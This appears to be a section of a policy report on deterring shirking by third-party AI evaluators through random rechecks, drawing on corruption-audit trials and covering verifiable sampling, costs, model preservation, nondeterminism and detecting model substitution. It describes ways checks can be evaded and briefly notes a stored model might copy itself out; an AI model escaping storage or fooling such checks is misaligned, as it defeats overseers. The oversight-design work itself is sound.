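Other trials have varied the chance of an audit without changing pay or appointments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain.

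Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used these to estimate what the road had cost to build. The difference between this estimate and the village's accounts was the missing spending. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken also built four short test roads with known amounts of material to find out how much goes missing when nobody steals.

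Missing spending averaged 27.7% in ordinary villages and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. For the roads alone, one analysis reduces the effect to about five percentage points, which could be due to chance. With small structures such as culverts included, the effect stays close to nine points in all of Olken's analyses. The threat of an audit alone seems to have been enough, because villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

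Still, about a fifth of the money went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were faults of procedure, such as incomplete ledgers or missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Missing spending in those villages fell to an estimated 6%. In terms of the deterrence condition, the sampling rate was at its maximum, but the penalty was small and the evidence was often too weak to impose it.

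Some officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism the auditors did not check. Where an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30%. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation but allows that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

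*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) reports a trial in Brazil that tested the same increase in audit risk on several kinds of work at once. In May 2009 the federal audit agency picked 120 municipalities in a public lottery, using the same machinery as the national lottery. It told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 municipalities a year later, which gave each a 25% chance of being audited, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere.

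| Activity | At the usual audit risk | Effect of the higher risk | Worst legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods and services | Evidence of corruption in 32% of purchases | Down by about 15 percentage points | Prison |
| Basic health care | Half of households got fewer than the required monthly visits | None detected | Loss of job |
| Cash payments to poor families | 14% of families got an amount that did not match their income | None detected | Loss of the benefit |

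The health workers are the closest parallel to an evaluator who shirks, and the higher risk of an audit had no detectable effect on them. Litschig and Zamboni suggest two reasons. Health workers had less to lose than purchasing officials, and an audit could seldom prove that they had shirked. Purchasing officials must document each step, so auditors can find evidence in the files, whereas clinic staff could deny patients' complaints that the clinic was often closed. However, this part of the trial was not very precise, and the results for monthly visits are compatible with anything from a 21-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration.

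Better evidence of who is absent can reduce absenteeism, at least for a while. Litschig and Zamboni describe an Indian scheme that recorded whether nurses were present at randomly selected health facilities. Absenteeism fell at first, but within eighteen months its own administrators had undermined the scheme and the effect had disappeared.

The purchasing result has other possible explanations. Officials may have hidden corruption better, moved it to funds that the agency did not audit, or delayed it until the risk of an audit fell again. Litschig and Zamboni found no sign of large shifts in spending or in what municipalities bought, but they could not rule out these explanations.

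In another case from Gujarat, more random checks achieved little. Alongside the trial with auditors, the same researchers arranged extra government inspections of factories, which raised the average from about two a year to four. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the factories complied only slightly more. An early report to the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), had attributed this to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. The later paper puts more weight on targeting. The regulator already sent its inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and random visits found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

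Even an announced audit rate affects behaviour only through what people believe about it. *Do government audits reduce corruption*, a study of Brazil's lottery audits, found that past audits also affected corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the results. An overseer that publishes its rechecks might therefore influence evaluators it has not yet checked.

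### From pollution readings to AI scores

The Gujarat trial gives some reason to think that rechecking a fifth of the work, as part of a wider reform, can change how private inspectors behave. But fabrication was widespread before the trial, which left a lot of room for improvement. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators fabricate results on that scale, so an overseer of AI evaluations can't use the 80% reduction to predict what rechecks would achieve.

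A gap between the first result and the recheck is harder to interpret for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. The auditors and the engineering colleges used the same technology and standard procedures, and the water leaving a factory at a given moment has a true concentration of each pollutant. A more careful measurement gets closer to that value, whether that value is above or below the first reading. Unless the factory's output changed between visits, a large gap means that somebody measured badly. An AI score has no such fixed value because it tends to rise with the tester's effort, so a gap may show only that the overseer tried harder.

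Paying evaluators by rank, as in Gujarat, would cancel out any advantage the overseer had equally on every test, because the ranking would not change. But an evaluator that happened to test the models that gain most from extra effort would rank badly through no fault of its own, and such luck would take many rechecks to even out.

There were many more rechecked measurements to average in Gujarat than there would be in the running example. A team of auditors could take on up to 15 plants a year, with three visits to each and nine pollution measures in the index. Rechecking 20% of these readings would give about 80 rechecked readings a year for a fully booked team, although readings from the same visit are not independent. The evaluator in the running example would have four rechecked evaluations a year at a sampling rate of 0.1.

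An overseer could adapt Olken's test-road method to find out how large an innocent gap can be. It could commission two teams to test the same model, watch both closely enough to be sure they made the agreed effort, and record how far apart their scores were. Repeating this for different kinds of test would give a better estimate of the false alarm rate than a guess. Four test roads were enough for a rough correction because gravel behaves much the same from one village to the next. AI models vary more and change quickly, so the overseer would have to keep repeating the exercise.

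The Brazilian results suggest that records are valuable. An evaluator that files only a score is like the health workers, because it can always claim that it tried hard. If its contract requires it to keep logs of every run, the computing budget it used and the prompts it tried, its work becomes more like public purchasing, where auditors can use the files to check what happened.

Gujarat's pay bands avoided the question of proof in another way, because an auditor could be paid less without being found guilty of anything. AI evaluators could accept similar terms in their contracts. But the gap between the top and bottom bands was 39% of the average fee, and the same share of a $104,000 fee is about $40,000. The evaluator in the running example saves $60,000 each time it shirks, so the overseer would need a further threat, such as the loss of future work.

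## Choosing which evaluations to redo and paying for it

The pollution readings in Gujarat were easy to sample because a technician could repeat one without repeating the others. An AI evaluation may contain hundreds of tasks that share the same software, so the overseer has to decide how much of the evaluation to include in the random draw.

### What to draw

In the running example, each of the evaluator's 40 evaluations has a 0.1 chance of being redone in full. The overseer could instead redo a few tasks from every evaluation, so that none goes unchecked, but it would then have to set up all 40 tests. If half of the $150,000 for a recheck goes on set-up and half on running the tasks, redoing a tenth of the tasks in every evaluation would cost $3.3 million a year, compared with $600,000 for four complete rechecks.

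Thin checks are also worse at distinguishing good work from bad. Suppose they flag 12.5% of shirked evaluations and still flag 5% of diligent ones. An $800,000 penalty would deter shirking as well as before, because checking every evaluation makes up for the low chance of detection. But a diligent evaluator would be wrongly flagged twice a year on average, and its expected loss would rise from $4,000 to $40,000 per evaluation.

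A third option is to draw a whole risk area, such as all of the evaluator's cyber tests. This reduces set-up work if the tests share tools. Suppose the 40 evaluations fall into ten areas of four, and the overseer redoes one area a year. An evaluator that shirks throughout one area then has a 10% chance of at least one flag, compared with 28% if the overseer draws evaluations separately. The expected number of flags is the same, so the choice makes little difference if each case brings a separate fine. It matters more if the penalty is losing accreditation.

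### Drawing after the report is in

The overseer should announce the sampling rate before the work begins, but draw the sample only after the evaluator files its report. An evaluator that knew in advance which four evaluations the overseer would redo could work properly on those and shirk on the other 36, saving $2.16 million at no risk. Verdict, a business news site, describes the same danger in elections, where anyone who can predict which districts auditors will review can tamper with the others.

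The re-performance rate has to be public. If the overseer keeps it secret, an optimistic evaluator may assume it is close to zero and shirk. An honest evaluator also needs to know the rate to work out what false alarms will cost it and set its fee.

The filed report must be final. If evaluators could revise their reports after the draw, they could shirk on every evaluation and then redo only the selected ones properly. The overseer should therefore collect the logs and the description of the method together with the score.

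A fixed yearly number of rechecks causes a similar problem. If the overseer always redoes exactly four evaluations and has finished by June, the evaluator can safely shirk until December. Drawing separately for each report avoids this but makes the workload uneven. With 40 reports a year and a 10% chance of redoing each, the overseer would have to redo eight or more in about 4% of years, at a cost of at least $1.2 million. It needs a reserve for those years, since evaluators could shirk if they knew it had run out of money. Waiting until the end of the year to draw four reports would keep the cost constant, but by then the developer may have changed or withdrawn some of the models.

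### Who draws, and how others can check

Neither the evaluator nor the developer can run the draw, because both have a stake in which evaluations are redone. The overseer has a stake too, since it might prefer to avoid an expensive recheck or an argument with a powerful developer. Even an honest overseer would have trouble proving that it had not influenced the selection. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that, for audits in general, outsiders have no reason to believe the selection was random if the process is opaque.

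The solution is a procedure that anybody can repeat:

1. The overseer publishes a numbered list of the filed reports, with the sampling rate for each.
2. It names a public random number that does not exist yet, such as the result of next week's lottery.
3. Once that number is out, a published formula combines it with each report's number to give a value between 0 and 1.
4. The overseer redoes every report whose value is below its sampling rate.

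If report 17 has a rate of 0.1 and is assigned the number 0.063, the overseer redoes the evaluation because the number is below the rate. Evaluators can check that their reports are on the list and repeat the calculation. *Verifiable Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2023) describes a method with the same aim, mainly for choosing the committee that nominates leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

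The random number could also come from a beacon, a service that regularly publishes random values. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a reference design for beacons and lists financial audits of officials and quality checks on batches of goods among the possible uses. A beacon's operator could know the values in advance and tell a friend when to file. Under NIST's design, a beacon can mix in outside public values to prove that it did not compute certain outputs early. An overseer could also combine a beacon with a lottery, so that no single operator controls the result.

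Publishing the rates may reveal too much if they depend on confidential test scores. In a toy example from NIST that addresses this problem, an agency picks officials for financial audits with probability proportional to a risk score, which it calculates from private facts such as salary. The agency can use cryptography to lock in those facts before the draw and prove that it calculated the probabilities correctly, without revealing the facts.

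### Whether every report should face the same chance

Shirking lowers scores, so a report that a model is dangerous needs little checking for effort. For the same reason, the lender in Townsend's model audits only borrowers who report a low income. Among the reassuring reports, those just below a safety threshold deserve the most attention. If a developer must hold a model back once it scores 50% on some test, a small amount of shirking could turn 52% into 48% and change the decision. Shirking would have to lower the score far more to turn 52% into 5%.

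Such large errors do happen, however. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a small computing budget and 30% on a budget 25 times as large. So the band of reports that count as "near the threshold" may have to be wide.

Suppose 10 of the 40 reports fall in that band. The overseer can still afford four rechecks a year on average, so it rechecks those ten at a rate of 0.3 and the other 30 at a rate of 0.033. The penalty needed to deter shirking falls to $267,000 for the first group but rises to $2.4 million for the second. If the overseer leaves the penalty at $800,000, shirking on a report in the second group adds only $20,000 to the expected penalty and saves $60,000. The evaluator would then shirk wherever it expected a score well below the threshold.

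Every group needs a minimum recheck rate, which depends on the largest penalty the evaluator can pay. With four rechecks a year, any left after meeting these minimums can go to reports near the threshold.

| Largest possible penalty | Minimum rate for every report | Rate available for the 10 near-threshold reports |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $1.0 million | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| $1.6 million | 0.05 | 0.25 |
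| $2.4 million | 0.033 | 0.3 |

If the evaluator can lose at most $800,000, the overseer has just enough rechecks to deter shirking on all 40 evaluations, and only if every evaluation is rechecked at the same rate. If the evaluator can lose at most $500,000, the minimum rate that deters shirking is 0.16, so four rechecks cover only 25 evaluations. Spreading them evenly over all 40 would deter no shirking, so the overseer would do better to protect the 25 that matter most. Das and colleagues prove a similar result for benefit claims. Below a certain audit budget, no way of distributing the audits rules out an outcome in which everybody makes the most profitable claim.

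### How evaluators might respond

The figures above treat the two groups as fixed, but the evaluator's effort affects which group a report falls into. If a model would score just below the threshold in a proper test, a diligent evaluator reports that score and faces a re-performance rate of 0.3. An evaluator that shirks reports a much lower score and faces a rate of 0.033. With a penalty of $2.4 million for both groups, the diligent evaluator expects to lose $36,000 to false alarms and the shirker expects to lose $64,000. The $28,000 difference is too small to deter shirking, which would require a penalty of $5.1 million.

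Tying the penalty to the rate solves this problem. If the overseer charges $267,000 in the high-rate group and $2.4 million in the low-rate group, a diligent evaluator expects to lose $4,000 wherever its report lands, and a shirker expects to lose $64,000. Moving between groups then gains nothing. Das and colleagues use the same principle to set audit rates. Their formula for the probability of auditing a report of type k is

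p(k) = [pay(k) − u] / pen(k)

where pay(k) is what the claimant receives for that report, pen(k) is the penalty for a false one, and u is the gain from lying that remains after allowing for the penalty. Choosing one value of u for all the tempting reports makes them equally attractive to a liar.

The overseer could also sort evaluations before the work starts by facts the evaluator cannot influence, such as the severity of the possible harm or the score of the developer's previous model. The evaluator would then know which evaluations had the low rate, so the minimum would still apply.

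Under a looser arrangement, the overseer would publish the minimum rate, draw those rechecks at random, and choose a few more on suspicion. Evaluators could not plan around the extra checks so easily. Duflo and colleagues' simulations of factory inspections suggest that targeted checks can also achieve more than random ones. But nobody can verify a choice based on suspicion as they can a random draw, so an overseer could use this discretion to favour or harass particular evaluators.

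In the model of Das and colleagues, raising the rates when an unusual number of low scores arrive does no better than fixing the rates in advance. Their proof assumes that no single claimant can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in a market with a handful of AI evaluators.

### Evaluations that are too important to sample

Random checks may deter shirking, but at a rate of 10% they leave 90% of the results unverified. That is acceptable when each mistake does limited harm. But for a test of whether a model could help somebody cause a pandemic, the overseer probably wants to know that this particular result is right.

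A recheck can be worth its cost even if it deters nobody. Suppose 2% of reassuring reports are wrong and a recheck would correct 80% of those. If each recheck costs $150,000, rechecks pay for themselves when a wrong report would cause more than about $9.4 million of harm. A serious biological or cyber attack could easily cause more harm than that.

Deterrence also works badly when evaluations are rare and expensive. At a recheck rate of 0.1, an evaluator that does one such job every three years would be rechecked about once in 30 years, and by then it may have left the business. If shirking on the job saved $1 million, the penalty would have to be $13.3 million. If the recheck were certain, the penalty could be $1.33 million. The evaluator would know the recheck was coming, but that does no harm when it has no unchecked work to neglect.

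### What the computing costs

The best public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many AI agents through the same tests. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine tests. That is less than $2 a run, but most agents attempted each task only once. Running everything eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

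Costs vary greatly from one model to another. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that an agent's attempt at one software repair task on the same leaderboard cost from $0.08 to $32. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one agent. About $8,000 of this pays for running the agent, and most of the rest pays for another model to grade the work. Hugging Face puts eight repeats at more than $75,000.

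For tests of dangerous abilities, AISI reports that one attempt at a cyber task with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) costs about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues used results from 71 such tasks with five attempts at each, which would cost about $3,550 per model at $10 an attempt.

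On these figures, most of the $150,000 in the running example would go to skilled labour. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single test could take a person-week before they built shared software that cut the time to hours. An overseer could lower its own costs by requiring evaluators to file their tests in a common format that it can run directly.

An evaluator's reported spending is weak evidence of effort, so the overseer should ask for the logs of tokens used. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated costs on the same leaderboard from such logs. One run with a published cost of $489 came to $42, because of how the published figure counted stored text that the model had reused.

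### Tests with people and laboratories

Evaluations that measure how much a model helps a person are much harder to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five biology tasks, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of full-time work, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026), a body that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

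METR also says that most of these costs are fixed, so letting the same participants use another model is straightforward. That helps someone testing two models at once, but it is much less useful to an overseer redoing a finished trial, who has to recruit and train new participants because the original ones are no longer novices. Recruitment can be slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers invited more than 7,000 people to a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and ended up with 527 usable teams.

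Cheaper designs leave out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and computer-based tasks to groups of 10 and 47 novices. An overseer could repeat that study much more easily than a laboratory trial. For a full laboratory trial, the overseer would probably do better to place its own observers in the room from the start. They could watch the evaluator recruit, train and supervise people, although that would be inspection, not re-performance.

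### Redoing only some of the tasks

For plain question sets, a small sample can replace the full set. Hugging Face describes work that cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

Agent tests can be shrunk by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5. They usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, and each task is a long run in which one early mistake can ruin the result. Performance also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, so tasks that separate good agents from bad ones under one scaffold may not do so under another. Tests in which the agent has to train a model can hardly be shrunk at all.

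The savings vary even among similar tests. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest set of tasks that reliably kept computer-operating agents in the right order. It needed 50 of the 295 tasks in one test, but 52 of the 63 in its successor.

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. That product is highest when p is one half, so tasks that everybody or nobody solves provide little information. The method cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and preserved the rankings, but predictions of the full score became much less accurate for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method to measure absolute ability, which a safety threshold requires.

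An overseer looking for shirking has an easier job because it only needs to compare the two results on the same tasks, not estimate the full score. If a few dozen tasks show a large gap, it can redo the rest to find out whether the model crosses the threshold. It should not redo only the tasks that the model failed the first time, since some of those failures were bad luck and the second result would look better even with no extra effort.

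The overseer should draw the tasks to redo at random after the evaluator submits its report, perhaps taking more from the middle range of difficulty. It should not use a fixed list, which Ndzomga recommends for leaderboards, because an evaluator that knew the list would work hard on those tasks and neglect the others.

Redoing fewer tasks lowers the cost of a recheck less than proportionally, because the set-up cost stays the same. If set-up takes half of the $150,000, redoing half the tasks lowers the cost by a quarter, to $112,500. The same yearly budget then pays for 5.3 rechecks instead of four, which raises the sampling rate to 0.13. But with fewer tasks, a real gap is harder to tell from chance. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.05, the overseer gains only if the detection probability stays above 0.61.

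An overseer can also save money by making fewer repeat attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that tracks the uncertainty in a model's score and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough or more data has stopped changing it. On public tests that included mathematics, science and writing, the program cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%. The savings will probably be smaller on tests of dangerous abilities, where a single rare success may be what matters. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

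Evaluators could use the program too. It records the reason for every decision to stop, so an overseer could see whether an evaluator stopped early to save money or because the estimate had settled.

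## Keeping the model the same for the second test

If the model has changed since the evaluator tested it, that change, rather than the evaluator's effort, may explain a gap between the two results. The overseer therefore needs the model as it was on the day of the first test. This requires keeping both the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the software through which testers reach the model, because each layer of that software can affect the score.

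### What has to stay fixed

| What can change | Why the second score might be lower | Why it might be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer has trained the model to refuse more, or compressed it to save money | Further training has made the model more capable |
| Safety filters | Filters that were off in the first test now block answers | Filters that were on in the first test are now off |
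| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each task) | A new line asks for brief answers | A new line asks the model to check its work |
| Reasoning settings | The model has less room to think before it answers | It has more room |
| Tools | A tool is missing or behaves differently | The model has a better search or coding tool |
| Test environment | Somebody has fixed a flaw that allowed a shortcut | Somebody has repaired tasks that used to crash |
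| Live web content | Useful pages have disappeared | Somebody has posted the solutions |

Safety filters are probably the easiest of these to get wrong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. An overseer who repeated such a test through the public product would get a low score because of refusals, and would wrongly clear an evaluator whose own score was low because it had shirked. If the evaluator had tested with the filters on and the overseer with them off, the overseer would get a higher score and wrongly conclude that a diligent evaluator had shirked.

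Small changes to a product can also go unnoticed. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction to make its coding product less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the product's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. This was one of three faults that reached different users at different times, and Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce them at first. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality and that staff were using different builds from the public. Two teams could evidently test "the same" product in the same week and get different versions of it, although a 3% drop would not make a diligent evaluator look like a shirker.

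Internet access can raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. CAISI found that its instructions for one set of hacking puzzles had not forbidden models to look up the answers online. It also learned, only by reading transcripts that other testers had posted, that they ran a software repair test without internet access while CAISI had been running it with access.

The program that runs the model can also change its score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six such programs with the same weights, prompts and hardware. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems on one program and 62% on another. In half of the 20 combinations of model and test, the highest and lowest scores were no more than 3.2 points apart. The models were much smaller than the ones whose dangerous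 abilities worry governments, so the effect on those is uncertain, but an overseer should still ask which program the evaluator used. Pape and colleagues also surveyed 35,000 research papers and found that authors rarely mention which one they used.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if nothing in the table has changed, a model may answer the same request differently the second time. Some of this variation is by design, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but its answers still vary.

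Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. In a test described in the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. The outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can also change when a server reuses stored computation, even if it handles one request at a time.

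Rounding barely matters when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the largest effects for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. But one different token early on can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning, so *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests at temperature zero.

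An overseer can't expect to reproduce the evaluator's transcripts word for word on an ordinary server, so it has to compare averages over many attempts. More attempts reduce the random variation, but they don't remove a bias caused by a different serving program.

Thinking Machines Lab describes how to write the underlying code so that batch size no longer affects the result, though the code runs somewhat slower. If the evaluator and the overseer both tested the model on such a server, with the same hardware and the same random choices, a second run of the evaluator's declared method should match the first token for token. A mismatch would then be strong evidence that the evaluator hadn't run what it said it ran. This would work best for question sets, because an agent's tools can respond at slightly different speeds or in a different order, and the transcripts will then diverge even if the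 evaluator ran the method it declared.

### Preserving what the evaluator tested

The most reliable safeguard is for the developer to save a copy of the tested version before the evaluator files its report. The copy should include the filters, system prompt, settings and serving software as well as the weights.

To show later that nobody has altered the copy, the developer can give the overseer a cryptographic hash of it at the time of the first test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and with a modern hash nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code. When the recheck begins, the developer calculates the hash again under supervision, and if the codes match, the files are the same.

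A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer ran those files when the evaluator sent its requests. Cryptographers have ways of proving which model produced an answer, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A method that takes less computation needs the developer's cooperation. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its answers to help users notice changes in its systems, but users have to trust the company's label. A better way to link the preserved copy to the model tested is a behavioural fingerprint, a record of how the model answered a fixed set of questions during the first test. The overseer can put the same questions to the preserved copy and compare the answers.

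The test environment needs archiving as well. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved sites. The packages and sites can still change, so an evaluator should save the versions the model installed and copies of the pages it could read.

The developer of a closed model must then run the old version on its own servers for the few weeks the recheck takes, even if that version is no longer on sale.

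### What developers promise

In the most relevant public promise, *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic says it will keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

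The company's reasons for the policy include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare, but not checking old evaluations. The policy would only partly support such checks, because it covers weights but doesn't mention filters, system prompts or tools. If an outside evaluator tests a trial version and the developer then modifies it before release, the policy doesn't clearly cover the trial version, which may be the one the overseer needs.

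Keeping the weights doesn't give anyone access to the model either. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model open to paying users of its chat product and to others on request, but in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it does not commit to doing the same for every later model. An overseer would need less, since a recheck only requires running one old model privately for a short time.

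The essay *On model weight preservation* points out that storing a model's weights could be reckless if the model turned out to be extremely dangerous, because somebody might steal them or the AI might copy itself out. An overseer could reduce this risk by requiring storage only until the period for rechecks ends. But it would be perverse to let a developer delete a model as too dangerous while a check of the report that it was harmless is still pending.

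### Detecting a change from outside

If the overseer doesn't control a copy of the model, it has to judge from the model's answers whether the developer is still serving the same version. Researchers have recently developed ways to do this that require very few resources. The main difficulty is that tests sensitive enough to detect a small update also react to harmless changes.

To check whether a model has changed, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send it the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. They then compare each token's average log probability between earlier and later requests. They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 1 means it perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hourly monitoring would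 cost about $0.14 a year per model, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, provide the probabilities.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for inputs on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so a model that used to alternate between two answers starts to give only one. The method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for models given one more step of training.

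Larger substitutions are easier to find. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, such as a particular number, and these preferences differ between models. The method asks five such questions 50 times each, at a total cost of less than $0.05, and compares the pattern of choices with a stored one. For the four models studied most closely, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. That figure is an average over 16 cases, 15 in which the model had been replaced and one in which nothing had changed, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

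False alarms become much more common if the settings differ. When Miao and colleagues changed only the system prompt or similar settings, the test often flagged the model as a different one. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the larger changes caused a false alarm every time. This sensitivity is partly useful for a recheck, because a new system prompt can also change a score. But the overseer would not know whether the developer had retrained the model or only added a line of instructions.

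*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, tolerates ordinary differences in settings and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. This tolerance weakens detection. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time. Its worst result was for an older version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It detected that substitute 42% of the time when the requests fixed the settings and kept answers short, but never when they used the default settings and allowed longer answers. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to run part of the test.

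These checks matter because an evaluator that buys access to a model through a reseller might test the wrong model without knowing it. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions its researchers tried, with no false alarms, and then found that 7 of 28 resellers' services did not match the model they advertised.

In the recheck scheme, the overseer should collect the behavioural fingerprint itself during the first test. If the evaluator collected it, one that was shirking could deliberately spoil the record, for instance by using an odd system prompt. The preserved model would then appear to have changed, and the evaluator could argue that no fair comparison was possible. The fingerprint questions should also look like ordinary test items, because a developer that recognised them could send only those to the old version. If the check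 raises an alarm, the overseer should ask the developer about it, since none of these tests can show what changed or why.

### When the old version is gone

Suppose the evaluator reported that a model solved 20% of the tasks, and the developer has since replaced that version and kept no copy. The overseer can still learn something by testing the updated model twice. The repeat run follows the evaluator's declared method exactly. The standard-effort run uses the methods and budget that a diligent evaluator would have had at the time under the same contract.

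| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's method | 20% (reported) | 28% (repeat run) |
| Standard effort | unknown | 46% (standard-effort run) |

The method is the same across the first row, so the overseer attributes the 8-point rise to the update. The model is the same down the second column, so the remaining 18 points come from the difference in effort. Without the repeat run, the overseer would see only a 26-point gap and might blame the evaluator for all of it.

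The overseer wants to know what score standard effort would have produced on the original version. Adding 18 points to 20% gives an estimate of 38%, which assumes that standard effort raises the score by the same number of points on both versions. Other assumptions fit the three known scores just as well.

| Assumption about effort | Estimated score on the original version | Points due to effort |
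|---|---|---|
| It adds the same number of points to both versions | 38% | 18 |
| It multiplies the odds of success by the same factor | 35% | 15 |
| It multiplies the score by the same factor | 33% | 13 |

Newer models often gain more from extra effort, so 18 points is more likely to be too high than too low. If an even older version is still available, the overseer can run both methods on it as well. If standard effort adds 10 points there and 18 on the updated model, the figure for the missing version probably lies between the two. To be fair to the evaluator, the overseer should base any penalty on the low end of that range.

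An error in the other direction arises if the evaluator lied about its method. For example, it may have declared ten attempts at each task but made only two. The repeat run makes ten, so the score rises, and the overseer mistakes part of that rise for the effect of the update. Repeating the test on the original model would have exposed the lie, but without that model the overseer has to rely on the evaluator's logs to find out how many attempts it made.

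The fallback doesn't work when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. If the updated model scores 92% with the evaluator's method and 96% with standard effort, the test has become too easy to show how much effort mattered before. Both runs may also score close to zero if the developer has trained the new version to refuse the tasks.

Missing copies therefore make the scheme more expensive. If the overseer always had to use the fallback, and this cut the detection probability in the running example from 0.8 to 0.6 and raised the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.15, the penalty at a sampling rate of 0.1 would have to rise from $800,000 to $1.3 million. A diligent evaluator's expected loss would rise from $4,000 to $20,000 per evaluation. The second set of runs would also add to the $150,000 cost of each recheck.

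### How long a check can wait

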